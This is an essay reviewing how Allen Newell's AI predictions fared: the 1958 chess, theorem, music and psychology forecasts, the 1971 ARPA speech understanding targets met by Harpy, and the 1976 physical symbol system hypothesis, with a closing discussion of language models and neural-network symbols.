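# Allen Newell's predictions about AI, 1958 to 1992, and how they fared

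## What did Newell and Simon forecast in 1958, and did it come true?

Allen Newell (1927–1992) was an American scientist who helped found artificial intelligence and cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information. He studied physics at Stanford, where he also took courses from George Polya, a mathematician who wrote about how people discover proofs. In 1950 he joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, where he met Herbert Simon in 1952. Simon was a social scientist from what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his friend, Simon (1997) recalls that they found common ground within minutes. Both cared about heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search towards a solution without guaranteeing one.

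Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw. The program began finding proofs of theorems in logic in the summer of 1956. It worked back from each theorem towards the axioms, following only some of the possible paths.

Newell made four kinds of claims about the future. In 1957 he and Simon issued forecasts with a ten-year deadline. In 1971 he chaired the group that set numerical targets for machines that understand speech. In 1976 he and Simon proposed a hypothesis about what any intelligent system must contain. In 1990 he argued that psychology was ready for a single theory of the mind, and offered a program called Soar as a candidate. We can judge a dated forecast by whether it came true on time, a hypothesis by the evidence, and a research programme by what other people manage to do with it.

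### The speech of 14 November 1957

The forecasts come from an address that Simon gave at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, which the society's journal printed early in 1958. Operations research is the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) told the profession that it had so far handled only "well-structured" problems, those that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are not like that. For example, drafting a sick-leave policy requires finding words, not numbers. Heuristic programs, they argued, would open up this larger class of problems.

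Their evidence was thin, and they admitted in the speech that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Most of their examples appear in extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors, another machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

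From this, and from the speed of progress, came four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories would come as computer programs, or else as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

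Some reprints, including the blog's, omit the last few words of the fourth prediction and stop at "qualitative statements". That ending makes the forecast nearly empty, since most theories in psychology have always consisted of qualitative statements. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted all four predictions, including the full wording of the fourth, in order to attack them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

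Simon also made a larger claim in the speech, without giving a date. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

The four predictions were as much Newell's as Simon's. Simon delivered them in the first person ("I am willing to make the following predictions"), but the published abstract calls the content "a joint product of the authors" and borrows a line from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau. In a 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the theorem and music forecasts with the words "we have predicted". Simon later wrote, in a review of their work published as Simon and Newell, that Newell had been in "full partnership from the very beginning".

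Simon made another famous forecast without Newell, that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, though Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so the forecast is less extreme in context than it sounds alone.

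### Chess

Chess headed the list because many early researchers thought that anyone who could explain master-level chess would also have explained human thinking.

When Newell designed a chess program on paper in 1955, he wrote that its mechanisms were so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work". The program that he, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 played legal but poor chess. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves, and according to Dreyfus nobody had improved it by 1965. Simon complained that critics who repeated this story had missed the program's purpose, which was to show that highly selective search could produce intelligent behaviour in a hard task. That seems a fair defence of the program, but it doesn't support the forecast, which was about winning.

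Chess programs had improved by the deadline, but they were still so far from the world title that the forecast failed by a wide margin. Richard Greenblatt at MIT had written a program that played respectable tournament chess, and his colleague Seymour Papert arranged for it to play Dreyfus, who lost badly. Papert (1968) tells the story in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, dated January 1968, two months after the ten years ran out. In August 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, guessed that a program would need ten more years to beat the reigning champion of Scotland.

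In 1997, about thirty years later than forecast, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Some people still quibbled, because the world title was not at stake. Crocker (1997) argued in *Re*, a message to a futurist mailing list, that Deep Blue would probably have gone out in the qualifying rounds because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Computers are now stronger than any human player, so that objection no longer holds.

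The way Deep Blue won is more awkward for Newell and Simon. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon had expected programmers to extract experts' rules of thumb and give them to the machine. Deep Blue relied on speed of calculation instead. One of its programmers, Joe Hoane, denied that it was an artificial intelligence project "in any way". Twenty years later, Google's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing millions of games against itself. So the predicted event happened, but the reasons the speech gave for expecting it had rather little to do with how it happened.

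### An important new theorem

The Logic Theorist was the obvious basis for the second forecast. It had proved 38 of the 52 theorems that its makers chose from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. These theorems were old and easy. Dreyfus noted that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without using heuristics. Another pioneer, Herbert Gelernter, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not.

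The best-known candidate of the period for an important new theorem was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby said that Gelernter's geometry program had found it and that it was new. Dreyfus replied that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300, and Papert then explained that no program had found it. In 1956 Marvin Minsky had proposed some heuristic rules for a future geometry program, and people arrived at the proof by applying those rules by hand. The proof compares triangle ABC with the same triangle read as ACB. Side AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The argument is elegant, but it was not an important new theorem, and by 1967 the forecast had failed.

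Whether a computer has since met the forecast depends on how strictly one reads "discover and prove". The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map, was proved with a computer's help in 1976. It does not qualify, because people devised the proof and used the machine to work through cases. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that Herbert Robbins posed in the 1930s and that automated reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory answered in 1996. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, an early attempt to score the forecasts, thought this was the closest match so far but objected that the program had only proved the theorem, not discovered it.

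That objection may be too strict. The 1957 speech described the Logic Theorist as discovering *proofs*, and by that usage a machine that proves someone else's conjecture has made a discovery. The Robbins result then meets the forecast after 39 years if it counts as important, though the case for its importance is weaker than the case for calling it a discovery.

Argonne argued in a press release, which Sullivan quotes, that the problem was important because it had puzzled mathematicians and logicians for more than 60 years, including some of the best of the century. Argonne had an interest in promoting its own result, but a problem that such people had failed to solve for so long was at least a serious one.

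Someone could reject the Robbins proof because Robbins, not the machine, thought of the question. If proving the theorem is enough, the second forecast had come true by 1996, 29 years after the deadline.

### Music

The third forecast required less progress than the others, since a competent judge had supposedly already found the ILLIAC's output interesting. It is also the hardest to score, because Newell and Simon did not specify which critics had to agree, or how many. The forecast required "critics" to find "considerable aesthetic value", but the 1957 judgment came from one friendly judge, and "aesthetically interesting" is weaker praise. The forecast seems to have failed, since neither Dreyfus in 1965 nor Papert in 1968 mentioned a piece of computer music that met that standard, and Papert at least had every reason to.

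Thirty years later the candidate was EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. In *Music*, a follow-up to his scoring of the forecasts, Sullivan (1997) reported the opinion of the researcher Anders Sandberg, who called EMI's work computer-assisted composition but thought it could fool at least some people in a musical Turing test. Music that fools listeners may still not win over critics, who can admire a pastiche without thinking it has much value. At the start of 2019, a sceptical blogger wrote in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* that computers could write music but nobody seemed to listen to it. This is one man's impression and concerns audiences rather than critics, but it suggests that no agreed moment of success had arrived by then. The forecast may have come true since, but its wording gives no way to fix a date.

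### Psychology

Newell and Simon could do more to bring about the fourth forecast than the others, and they tried to make it come true. In October 1957 the Social Science Research Council, which funds and organises research in the United States, set up a committee on the simulation of thought by computer. The next summer it held a training institute at RAND with Newell and Shaw among the staff, according to the council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*.

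Psychologists generally did not take up computer simulation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been an early adopter because its co-founder George Miller favoured the approach. They found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the 1960s, and as late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thought. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Newell and Simon had federal money for simulation from about 1961, but Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists in their own department "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

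Nobody seems to have counted how many psychological theories took the form of programs in 1967. But if the Harvard centre was running none two years later, and the department at Carnegie had to be coaxed, the share across all of psychology, including its clinical, social and developmental branches, must have been tiny and far short of the "most" that Newell and Simon forecast.

The second half of the forecast, about statements that describe programs, did better in the long run. Once personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s, psychologists began to describe cognition as computation almost routinely, and Simon thought that the number of people at Carnegie working in this style had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists accept a theory modelled on a tool only after they have got used to the tool, and Simon told them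 he found this explanation convincing. But psychologists can speak of memory "storage" without writing or describing a program. Working computer models of the mind came later and remained one approach among several, so the forecast as worded has not come true, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein also count it as unfulfilled.

### Bellman, Dreyfus and the verdicts since

The first attack came four months later, in Bellman (1958), *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND and the inventor of dynamic programming, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke is a good one, because someone who predicts an advance can always say it is still coming. It applies better to the "visible future" than to the four forecasts, which had deadlines.

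Bellman also thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, answered each of his charges and conceded none. They wrote that the verbs meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Newell also signed this reply, which refers to "our predictions", and that should settle any remaining doubt that they were his as well as Simon's.

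Dreyfus went further in 1965. He saw the same pattern in chess, theorem proving and translation, where quick early success led to large claims and then unexpected difficulties. He argued that human thinking depends on abilities that step-by-step programs lack, such as a background awareness of cues we are not attending to, a feel for what is essential in a problem, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He concluded that significant progress in the harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He also accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping quiet about their failures at chess while Simon hinted in print that the championship was close.

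Papert's strongest rebuttal was to that last charge. The 1962 article that Dreyfus complained about reported an experiment in which human subjects followed a set of rules to find winning combinations, and it did not announce a chess program. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account in which they rated the existing programs "mediocre". Papert concluded that they had not been dishonest. He barely tried to defend the ten-year forecast, noting only that Dreyfus had not directly attacked Simon for making it.

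Each side was partly right in the larger argument. Muehlhauser expected little of the 1965 report but was impressed by it, and he judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. By his account, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also credit Dreyfus with much insight and some overstatement in *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a 2014 review of famous AI predictions. But Dreyfus wrote that *digital computers* could not do these things, and they have since won at chess and settled the Robbins conjecture. Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" as shorthand for one programmed in the style of the time. That reading is charitable, and other passages in the report support it, but Papert was entitled to respond to Dreyfus's literal wording.

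Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had access to the same facts as Newell and Simon in 1957 but was less confident. He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he also thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, and that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser suspects that a few hours with the optimists at the time might have persuaded him, but that a week or more of study would have left him closer to Shannon's view. Newell and Simon's "visible future" claim has no deadline, but Muehlhauser thinks that, read beside their ten-year forecasts, it suggests a few decades, and on that reading it also failed.

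Simon never withdrew the predictions. In September 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask him for the source of the one about chess. In their exchange, preserved as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, he conceded elsewhere that he had been off by a factor of four on chess. His defense is understandable, because plenty of people in 1957 would have said that the chess and theorem forecasts would never come true, whereas Simon was wrong only about the timing, by some decades. But the speech gave a figure of ten years, which would have badly misled anyone who planned a career or a budget around it.

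Newell seems to have left no such defence, and none of these retrospectives quotes a later verdict of his. If he gave one, the interviews in Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) are a likely place to find it. He did publish a paper in December 1962 on the trouble he was having organising his problem-solving programs, including the Logic Theorist and the chess program. He wrote that most of the problems were "unsolved to some extent". Dreyfus, who gave the field very little credit, praised the paper for "a candor rare in the field".

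## Did machines meet the speech understanding targets set in 1971?

The 1958 forecasts left people arguing about what counted as an important theorem or as music of value. In 1971 Newell helped write a prediction about speech understanding that was much easier to check. Speech understanding means responding correctly to a spoken sentence, even if the machine misidentifies a word.

### Pierce's letter and ARPA's study group

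In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a letter in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. A native speaker of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker is guessing all the time. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He expected little from special-purpose machines and called the research a waste of money. Furui (古井, 2015), in a Japanese retrospective with the same title, writes that the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition work for several years.

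Newell remembered the letter as "pretty incredible". In Norberg (1991), *An Interview with Allen Newell*, he said that Pierce had ended research on the subject at Bell Labs and more or less everywhere else. Some researchers at MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory wanted to revive it. At a meeting of scientists funded by ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, they persuaded Larry Roberts, who ran its computing office. Roberts told Newell that the programme was too big to start without advice that it was a good idea, and asked him to chair a study group.

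Newell had never worked on speech. He said he agreed "out of absolute obligation", a little of it to Raj Reddy, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon who was already building speech recognisers. "I was a device for Larry", he added. The man who commissioned the group hoped it would conclude that speech research had a future, so it was not a neutral panel.

### What the group promised

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the group's specifications. By 1976 a system should:

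- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of General American English
- work in a quiet room with a good microphone, after slight tuning to each speaker
- handle a slightly selected vocabulary of 1,000 words, with "a highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task
- interact gracefully, and require only natural adaptation by the user
- make semantic errors in less than 10% of sentences
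- respond in a few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions per second

A sentence counts as a semantic error if the system gets its meaning wrong. Mishearing "the" in a request for papers by Simon is not a semantic error if the system still fetches the right papers.

The group gave all this "a moderate chance of success", without putting a number on it. Simon and Newell had attached no odds at all to their 1957 predictions. "Many" speakers and "graceful" interaction are loose terms, but the vocabulary, error rate, speed and date are measurable.

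According to Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, ARPA spent $15 million over five years. Among the competing teams, Carnegie Mellon built two of the main systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, and the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). The System Development Corporation (SDC) worked with the research institute SRI for part of the programme and had its own system in the final comparison.

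### How Harpy worked

Lowerre and Reddy first demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. They had stored nearly all of its information about the language in one large network before it processed any speech.

Suppose a task allows only four sentences: "Show new papers", "Show two authors", "Find new papers" and "Find two authors". A compiler program first turns this grammar into a network of words. Paths lead from the starting point to "show" and "find", and from each of these to "new" and "two". "New" leads only to "papers", and "two" only to "authors". The compiler then replaces each word with a small network of the sounds in its possible pronunciations. It also adjusts the sounds where words meet, because people run words together, so that "find new" often comes out as "fine new". Every route through the finished network is one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence.

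Now someone says "Show new papers". Harpy cuts the recording into short segments of sound and works through them from left to right. At each segment it scores every node that it can reach from the paths still alive:

score of a node = how well the node matches the segment + best score of any path leading to it

The opening "sh" fits "show" well and "find" badly, so Harpy drops the paths through "find". If the speaker then swallows the "n" of "new", so that it sounds slightly more like the "t" of "two", a program that kept only the best path would choose "two" and could never reach "papers". Harpy keeps every path that scores within a set distance of the best one, so "new" survives in second place. The vowel that follows doesn't separate the two words, because they share it. But the next sound is the "p" of "papers", where the path through "two" requires the first vowel of "authors", so that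 path's score drops sharply and the sentence the speaker said becomes the best path.

This method is called beam search. The beam widens when several paths have similar scores and narrows when one is clearly ahead. Harpy's real task was to answer requests about a collection of documents. Its network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile, but Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

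### The tests of 1976

A steering committee that included Newell visited each site and watched the systems run. The table gives the results, which Lea later compiled and Erman and colleagues reprinted. The fourth column shows the average number of words the grammar allowed next, a rough guide to how hard the task was. Computing is measured in millions of instructions per second of speech.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Words allowed next | Semantic error | Computing |
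|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | – | many | – | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a semantic error of 5%, half what the target allowed, and it used less than a tenth of the computing allowed. On a machine running a million instructions per second, it would have needed 28 seconds to process one second of speech. The steering committee put its sentence accuracy at 91%, which is consistent with the 5% semantic error if the committee counted only sentences with every word right. The tests took place in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the specification required.

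The result is weakest on the number of speakers. Three men and two women are not obviously "many", and each first had to read about 20 training sentences, though the specification permitted slight tuning. Reddy's 1977 paper *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* also describes a test on strings of spoken digits. Harpy got 2% of the words wrong, and 7% when it used one set of sound templates for 20 speakers, ten of them new to it. That suggests the system did not depend heavily on a few familiar voices, although recognizing digits is much easier than recognizing a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

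Carnegie Mellon's claim that Harpy succeeded has support from outside the university. Donald Walker, who led the competing work at SRI, agreed in *Research on Speech Understanding and Related Areas at SRI* that the programme had ended with a system that met the specifications.

### Did Hearsay-II pass as well?

Newell told Norberg in 1991 that Harpy and Hearsay-II had met the specifications and that the other systems clearly had not. Records from the time do not support his claim about Hearsay-II.

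Hearsay-II was the more ambitious design. Separate programs, each handling one thing such as syllables, words or grammar, posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard" where the others could build on them or correct them. Reddy wrote in 1977 that Hearsay-II achieved "similar accuracy" to Harpy, but later in the same paper he gave its semantic error as 16% on Harpy's grammar and 26% on a more complex one. Those figures came from about 100 sentences of training data, which should, if anything, have made the system look more accurate than it was.

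The builders later claimed that Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of sentences correctly. That claim rests on a test of 23 new sentences, run after some small improvements in the three months following the official deadline. The system made semantic errors on two sentences (9%), and a third would have raised the rate to 13%, above the limit. All the sentences came from one speaker, so the test did not meet the requirement for "many" speakers.

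Erman and colleagues wrote that Hearsay-II "comes close to meeting the ambitious goals" and that only Harpy clearly met them. They had built Hearsay-II themselves and had every reason to judge it generously, so their account is more reliable than Newell's memory 15 years later.

They also explained why the simpler system won. Harpy was efficient enough to keep unpromising paths for longer, so it discarded the right answer less often. It had more information about how sounds change where words meet. Its design was also settled early, which left time for debugging, whereas the team assembled the final version of Hearsay-II only in August 1976. The last two reasons are accidents of scheduling, so the contest does not prove that the blackboard was a bad idea.

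### How much did the success mean?

Pierce could fairly have said that he had not called it impossible to build a machine that understands only sentences from a list, however long. An experiment by Erman and colleagues shows how much the narrow grammar helped. When they increased Hearsay-II's vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 under the tightest grammar, semantic errors rose from 5.9% to 11.8%. Errors reached 20.6% with a looser grammar, even though the vocabulary was smaller. The number of permitted sentences mattered more than the number of words. This makes the failures of HWIM and the SDC system hard to compare with Harpy's success, because their grammars allowed three to six times as many words at each point.

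The SRI team had aimed for something closer to conversation, in which a user could ask "What is the speed of the Lafayette?" and follow up with just "The Ethan Allen?". Its system never fully worked with a large vocabulary. Walker thought that the advances in grammar, meaning and dialogue would matter more in the long run than meeting the specifications. He had an interest in saying so, but Harpy's builders also doubted that its network could handle much richer language. The 1971 group had asked for an artificial syntax and a constrained task from the start, so none of this counts against the forecast. But it does limit what the forecast's success can show about machines understanding ordinary speech.

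Many speech scientists disliked the programme for a different reason. Newell said they had been living on a couple of million dollars a year when ARPA arrived with ten times as much and spent it on computer systems instead of the science of speech. He attributed their hostility to envy and a sincere belief that ARPA had made the wrong choice. His ratio looks too high, since Lea's figure of $15 million over five years is only $3 million a year. Lea, a speech scientist whose laboratory had worked for the programme, credited it with "powerful systems", but his review of the field led him to renew the call for better analysis of the sounds themselves, which was close to what the critics wanted.

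ARPA did not fund a second five years of speech research. The steering committee wrote a proposal, and Newell blamed George Heilmeier, the agency's director, for killing it. He said Heilmeier thought speech research was a boondoggle. Newell also gave another account, in which a congressional staff member cut a software programme and Heilmeier rescued it with most of the money meant for speech. He admitted that his memory of this was dim. In both accounts, the funding was lost for reasons other than Harpy missing a target.

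Newell's position is a more serious problem. He wrote the report that set the targets, then became chairman of the steering committee when its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, left to run ARPA's computing office. Halfway through, the committee dropped some of the competing projects. Only "public members", who were not supposed to be contestants, had the final vote. Newell was one of them, although he worked at the same institution as Reddy, whose team won. He conceded in 1991 that there was "a little inconsistency there". This conflict is a good reason to discount his opinion of Hearsay-II. It matters less for Harpy, where the margin was wide and a competitor agreed with the result.

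The targets were also partly self-fulfilling, because ARPA paid several teams to reach them and a committee kept those teams working towards them. Nobody did this for the 1958 chess forecast. Newell saw this funding and oversight as the programme's main virtue. In 1977 he joined a panel whose topics included the organisation of research (Walker, Erman and colleagues, 1977, *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding*). In 1991 he called the programme "an absolutely fabulous success technically speaking" and gave much of the credit to the final contest, which had forced people to "keep their nose to the grindstone".

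But he also recalled that ARPA had used the same scheme "like a cookie cutter" for automatic programming, the attempt to make computers write their own programs, and that it had failed. He thought those researchers had wanted to carry on with their existing work, whereas the speech researchers had no other way back into their subject. So a numerical target and a deadline did not guarantee success, and the 1971 group deserves some credit for choosing a difficult but achievable goal.

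Reddy led the winning team, so he was not impartial, but he was right to count the 1971 targets among the few five-year predictions in AI that had been "realized on time and within budget".

### From Dragon to modern speech recognition

The programme's most lasting idea came from Dragon, a system James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. Baker treated speech as a Markov process, a chain of hidden states in which each state has probabilities of leading to the next and of producing particular sounds. Dragon compared every possible path through its network. Across a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but it took five to ten times as long. Harpy kept Dragon's single network, left out the probabilities of moving between states and added the beam to speed up the search.

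Later researchers brought the probabilities back and estimated them from recordings. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx, which combined statistical learning with detailed models of speech. Reddy's later progress report, *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, describes it as the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary, whoever was speaking. Neural networks and far larger collections of recordings improved recognition further. As of 2025–26, ordinary phones can transcribe free conversation in many languages, without a fixed grammar or a training session for each speaker.

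## Is symbol manipulation necessary and sufficient for intelligence, as Newell and Simon claimed in 1976?

Harpy passed its test because its error rate was low enough, regardless of how it worked inside. Newell's next claim was about what every intelligent system contains. He and Simon proposed it as a law in their October 1975 lecture for the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, compared this law to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short, general statements that scientists use to decide where to look. The lecture appeared in print in March 1976.

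### What a physical symbol system is

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a pattern of charges in a computer's memory. An expression, such as "5X + 3 = 2X + 15", is a group of symbols in some physical relation, for example side by side. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them.

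An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. A file name designates a file because a computer given the name can open or delete the file. A system can interpret an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process, as a computer can with a line of a program.

Some further requirements exclude simple devices. A symbol must be able to designate any expression. The system must be able to build any expression and alter it in any way, expressions must last until something changes them, and there must be room for an essentially unlimited number of them. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although it responds to the temperature, it can't build a new expression. A general-purpose computer comes very close to meeting all the requirements.

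The hypothesis itself is one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." It makes two claims:

- **Necessity:** any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- **Sufficiency:** with the right organisation, any physical symbol system that is large enough can show general intelligence.

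Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence with the same scope as a person's. A system that has it can act in any real situation in a way that suits its goals and the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The hypothesis has no deadline, but it implied that programs that manipulate symbols should handle a steadily wider range of tasks, and that psychologists should find that such programs explain human thought. One intelligent creature or machine that worked without manipulating symbols would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised.

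### The companion claim about search

Newell and Simon also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. In their account, a system has a problem when it has a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. It generates expressions and modifies them until one passes the test.

Newell and Simon's example was a simple equation. With numbers filled in, it could be 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. An unintelligent generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the goal form, "X = some number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 3X + 3 = 15, subtracts 3 to get 3X = 12, and divides by 3 to get X = 4. Every step keeps the solution unchanged and brings the equation closer to the goal form, so the generator never has to undo a step.

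Most problems are harder. If each chess position allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Newell and Simon cited evidence that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, because they recognise about 50,000 patterns that suggest what to do. They concluded that intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next, and that the amount of searching does not measure it.

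This led Newell and Simon to a poor forecast about chess. They thought experience had shown brute-force search to be a "much less promising" route to good play than it had once seemed, but Deep Blue's fast search proved them wrong. AlphaZero fits their view better, even though it taught itself to play, because it uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and examines far fewer positions than conventional chess programs.

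Newell and Simon also expected two resources to determine the rate of progress over the next quarter-century: computing power and, "probably the more important", the number of talented young computer scientists. The success of Deep Blue within that period, and of neural networks after it, suggests that computing power mattered more.

### The evidence in 1976

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis empirical because they knew of no way to prove it by logic. They wrote that it "could indeed be false" and that only facts about the world could settle it.

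Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of programs, going back to the Logic Theorist. Chess programs had progressed from merely making legal moves to playing like beginners and then like serious amateurs. A few programs worked at a professional level, among them Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. But Newell and Simon conceded in the lecture that machines that had to see, understand speech or move around a room were nowhere near human performance. Each program handled one kind of task, so the claim about general intelligence was an extrapolation.

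Newell and Simon used evidence from psychology to argue that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence. They had built their General Problem Solver partly from transcripts of people thinking aloud, and they could compare its steps with what those people did. This is reasonable evidence that people manipulate symbols when they work through a logic puzzle, but much weaker evidence that they do so when they recognise a face or catch a ball.

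Newell and Simon also argued that their hypothesis had no serious competitor. Neither behaviourism, which explained action by learned responses, nor Gestalt psychology, which stressed the perception of wholes, had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task. They added that both theories were vague enough to be reinterpreted as information processing and absorbed into their own hypothesis. That ought to have worried them, because a hypothesis that can absorb its rivals is difficult to test. Their comparison with germ theory raises a similar problem. Germ theory holds up even though many diseases are not caused by germs, but a single exception would refute the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence.

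### Two readings, and a language model doing algebra

On a weak reading of the hypothesis, any program running on a digital computer is a physical symbol system, because the machine stores patterns, finds them by address and carries out instructions. On a strong reading, intelligence must come from explicit symbols that stand for things and from the processes that work on them. The lecture supports both readings. Newell and Simon wrote that their system bore "a strong family resemblance to all general purpose computers", but they also insisted that their claim was specifically about architecture and went far beyond the idea that a universal computer can carry out any computation.

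On the weak reading, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, counts as a symbol system whether or not it can solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. So does a weather simulation. When the model does solve such problems, its successes support the claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence. Any universal computer can run another's program if it has enough memory and time, so one generally intelligent program would show that every such computer could be generally intelligent. Language models have made this claim look much safer than it did in 1976. But on this reading the hypothesis gives engineers almost no guidance, because it permits every kind of program.

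Testing the strong reading requires looking at how the model reaches its answer. If the model writes out "3X + 3 = 15", then "3X = 12", then "X = 4", its written working closely resembles the symbol system in the lecture, because each line is an expression made by modifying the one before. A user can tell the model to call the equation Q and then ask it to double both sides of Q, so a symbol can designate an arbitrary expression. The model can also interpret an instruction such as "subtract 2X from both sides". Yet it chooses each word and number by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and no programmer gave it a rule for subtracting from both sides. If it answers "4" at once, no explicit symbols appear between question and answer, and the strong claim then depends on what is happening inside the network.

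### Symbols inside neural networks

Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, raised this issue in the 1980s. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, none of which represents the concept by itself. He suggested that rules about symbols describe such a network only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics for large objects. If he was right, the strong necessity claim is false, because the real causes of thought lie below the level of symbols.

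Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known reply to the connectionists in the same year. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. They argued that a network might lack this ability, and that a network that has it because it contains symbols with parts is only the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Seymour Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, thought the two camps had more in common than they admitted, because both were looking for one kind of mechanism that would apply everywhere.

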